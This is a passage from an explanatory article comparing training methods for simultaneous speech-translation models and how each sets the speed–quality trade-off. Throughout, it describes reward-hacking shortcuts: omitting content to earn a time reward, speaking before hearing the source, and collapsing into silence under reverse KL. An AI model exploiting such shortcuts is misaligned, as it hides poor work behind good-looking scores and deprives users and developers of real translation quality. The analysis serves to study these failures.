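Training took only 500 steps and about 10 hours of French speech, with no translations. BLEU was 35.6 at a delay of 2.8 seconds, 34.8 at 2.3 and 32.5 at 1.8, so cutting the first half-second lowered it by 0.8 points and cutting the next lowered it by 2.3. A cruder method did much worse. BLEU dropped sharply when the researchers just lowered the model's score for waiting, and when they raised its score for starting to speak by too much, it spoke without waiting for the French at all.

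Hsiao and colleagues protected the content of a spoken assistant's replies by training only the choice between speaking and silence. Choi and colleagues tried a similar separation of timing from wording and found no benefit. Their student model was already copying the teacher model's full predictions, which protected both its wording and its timing.

The student model stopped speaking when the researchers switched every KL divergence term from *forward* to *reverse*. Forward KL, which they normally use, penalises the student for giving a low probability to outputs the teacher is likely to produce. Reverse KL penalises it for producing outputs to which the teacher gives a low probability.

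They don't explain the collapse, but an invented example suggests a cause. Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "accepted" or "rejected", and only the teacher has heard which. The teacher gives the right word a probability of 70%, waiting 30% and the wrong word 0.01%. The student can't tell the two cases apart, so it has to give the same probabilities in both.

| Student's behaviour | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
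|---|---|---|
| Says each word 35% of the time and waits 30% | 0.48 | 2.6 |
| Says each word 1% of the time and waits 98% | 2.6 | 1.2 |

Under reverse KL, waiting is safe because the teacher never gives it a very low probability. Staying silent was therefore probably the easiest way to reduce the training error, much as leaving content out was the easiest way to earn ByteDance's time reward. A model may still have a shortcut even without a speed reward.

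The evidence for this method is narrower than the evidence for HPO or Hibiki-Zero. Choi's team tested one model in one language direction, mostly on single utterances, and measured quality with BLEU on automatic transcripts. Nobody has yet rated the translations for accuracy.

### Is the easy term gone?

Each method still needs someone to decide how fast the translator should be. For each method, the table shows where that decision is made and what a model might still exploit.

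| Method | What sets the speed | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| HPO | The gate, the maximum delay and the weight on speed | Junk or omissions that MetricX scores above −5 |
| Hibiki-Zero | $\alpha$, the references for partial translations and the pauses in the training data | Errors that BLEU penalises too little |
| *SimPOTrans* | Chunk length | Errors that COMET misses, and waiting for more speech |
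| *DIAL-S2ST* | How far ahead the teacher hears and the strength of the adapter | Silence, if the training error favours it |

HPO and Hibiki-Zero keep the speed reward under tighter conditions, so speaking sooner still earns more. In *SimPOTrans*, a person chooses the chunk length, and the model isn't directly rewarded for being faster. But the word-order reward indirectly encourages speed, and a model can raise it by leaving out words that don't fit the order. In *DIAL-S2ST*, the pressure to speak early comes from the teacher's two-second advantage.

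Letting the training data set the delay, instead of a reward, can also work badly. Kyutai says that the silences in the training data fully determine the original Hibiki's delay, and Lee and colleagues blame the timing of that data for the model's halting speech. *DIAL-S2ST* builds on Hibiki and moves its words even earlier, but Choi's team didn't measure how this affected the silences.

A chunk length chosen by a person is still safer than a speed reward in that it doesn't get shorter as training continues. Chunks that are too short make the translations worse, but a speed reward can push the model further towards the shortcut at every step. A fixed length also makes the trade-off easy to inspect, since anyone can run the same model with two-second and three-second chunks and compare the results.

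In the comparison by Tan's team, which is the closest thing to a direct test of these approaches, dropping the speed reward gave better neural scores than gating it. The result depends on one team's reproduction of HPO and on scorers that may miss omissions. A blind human comparison of the content conveyed at equal delays would be more convincing, but none of the four teams has published one.
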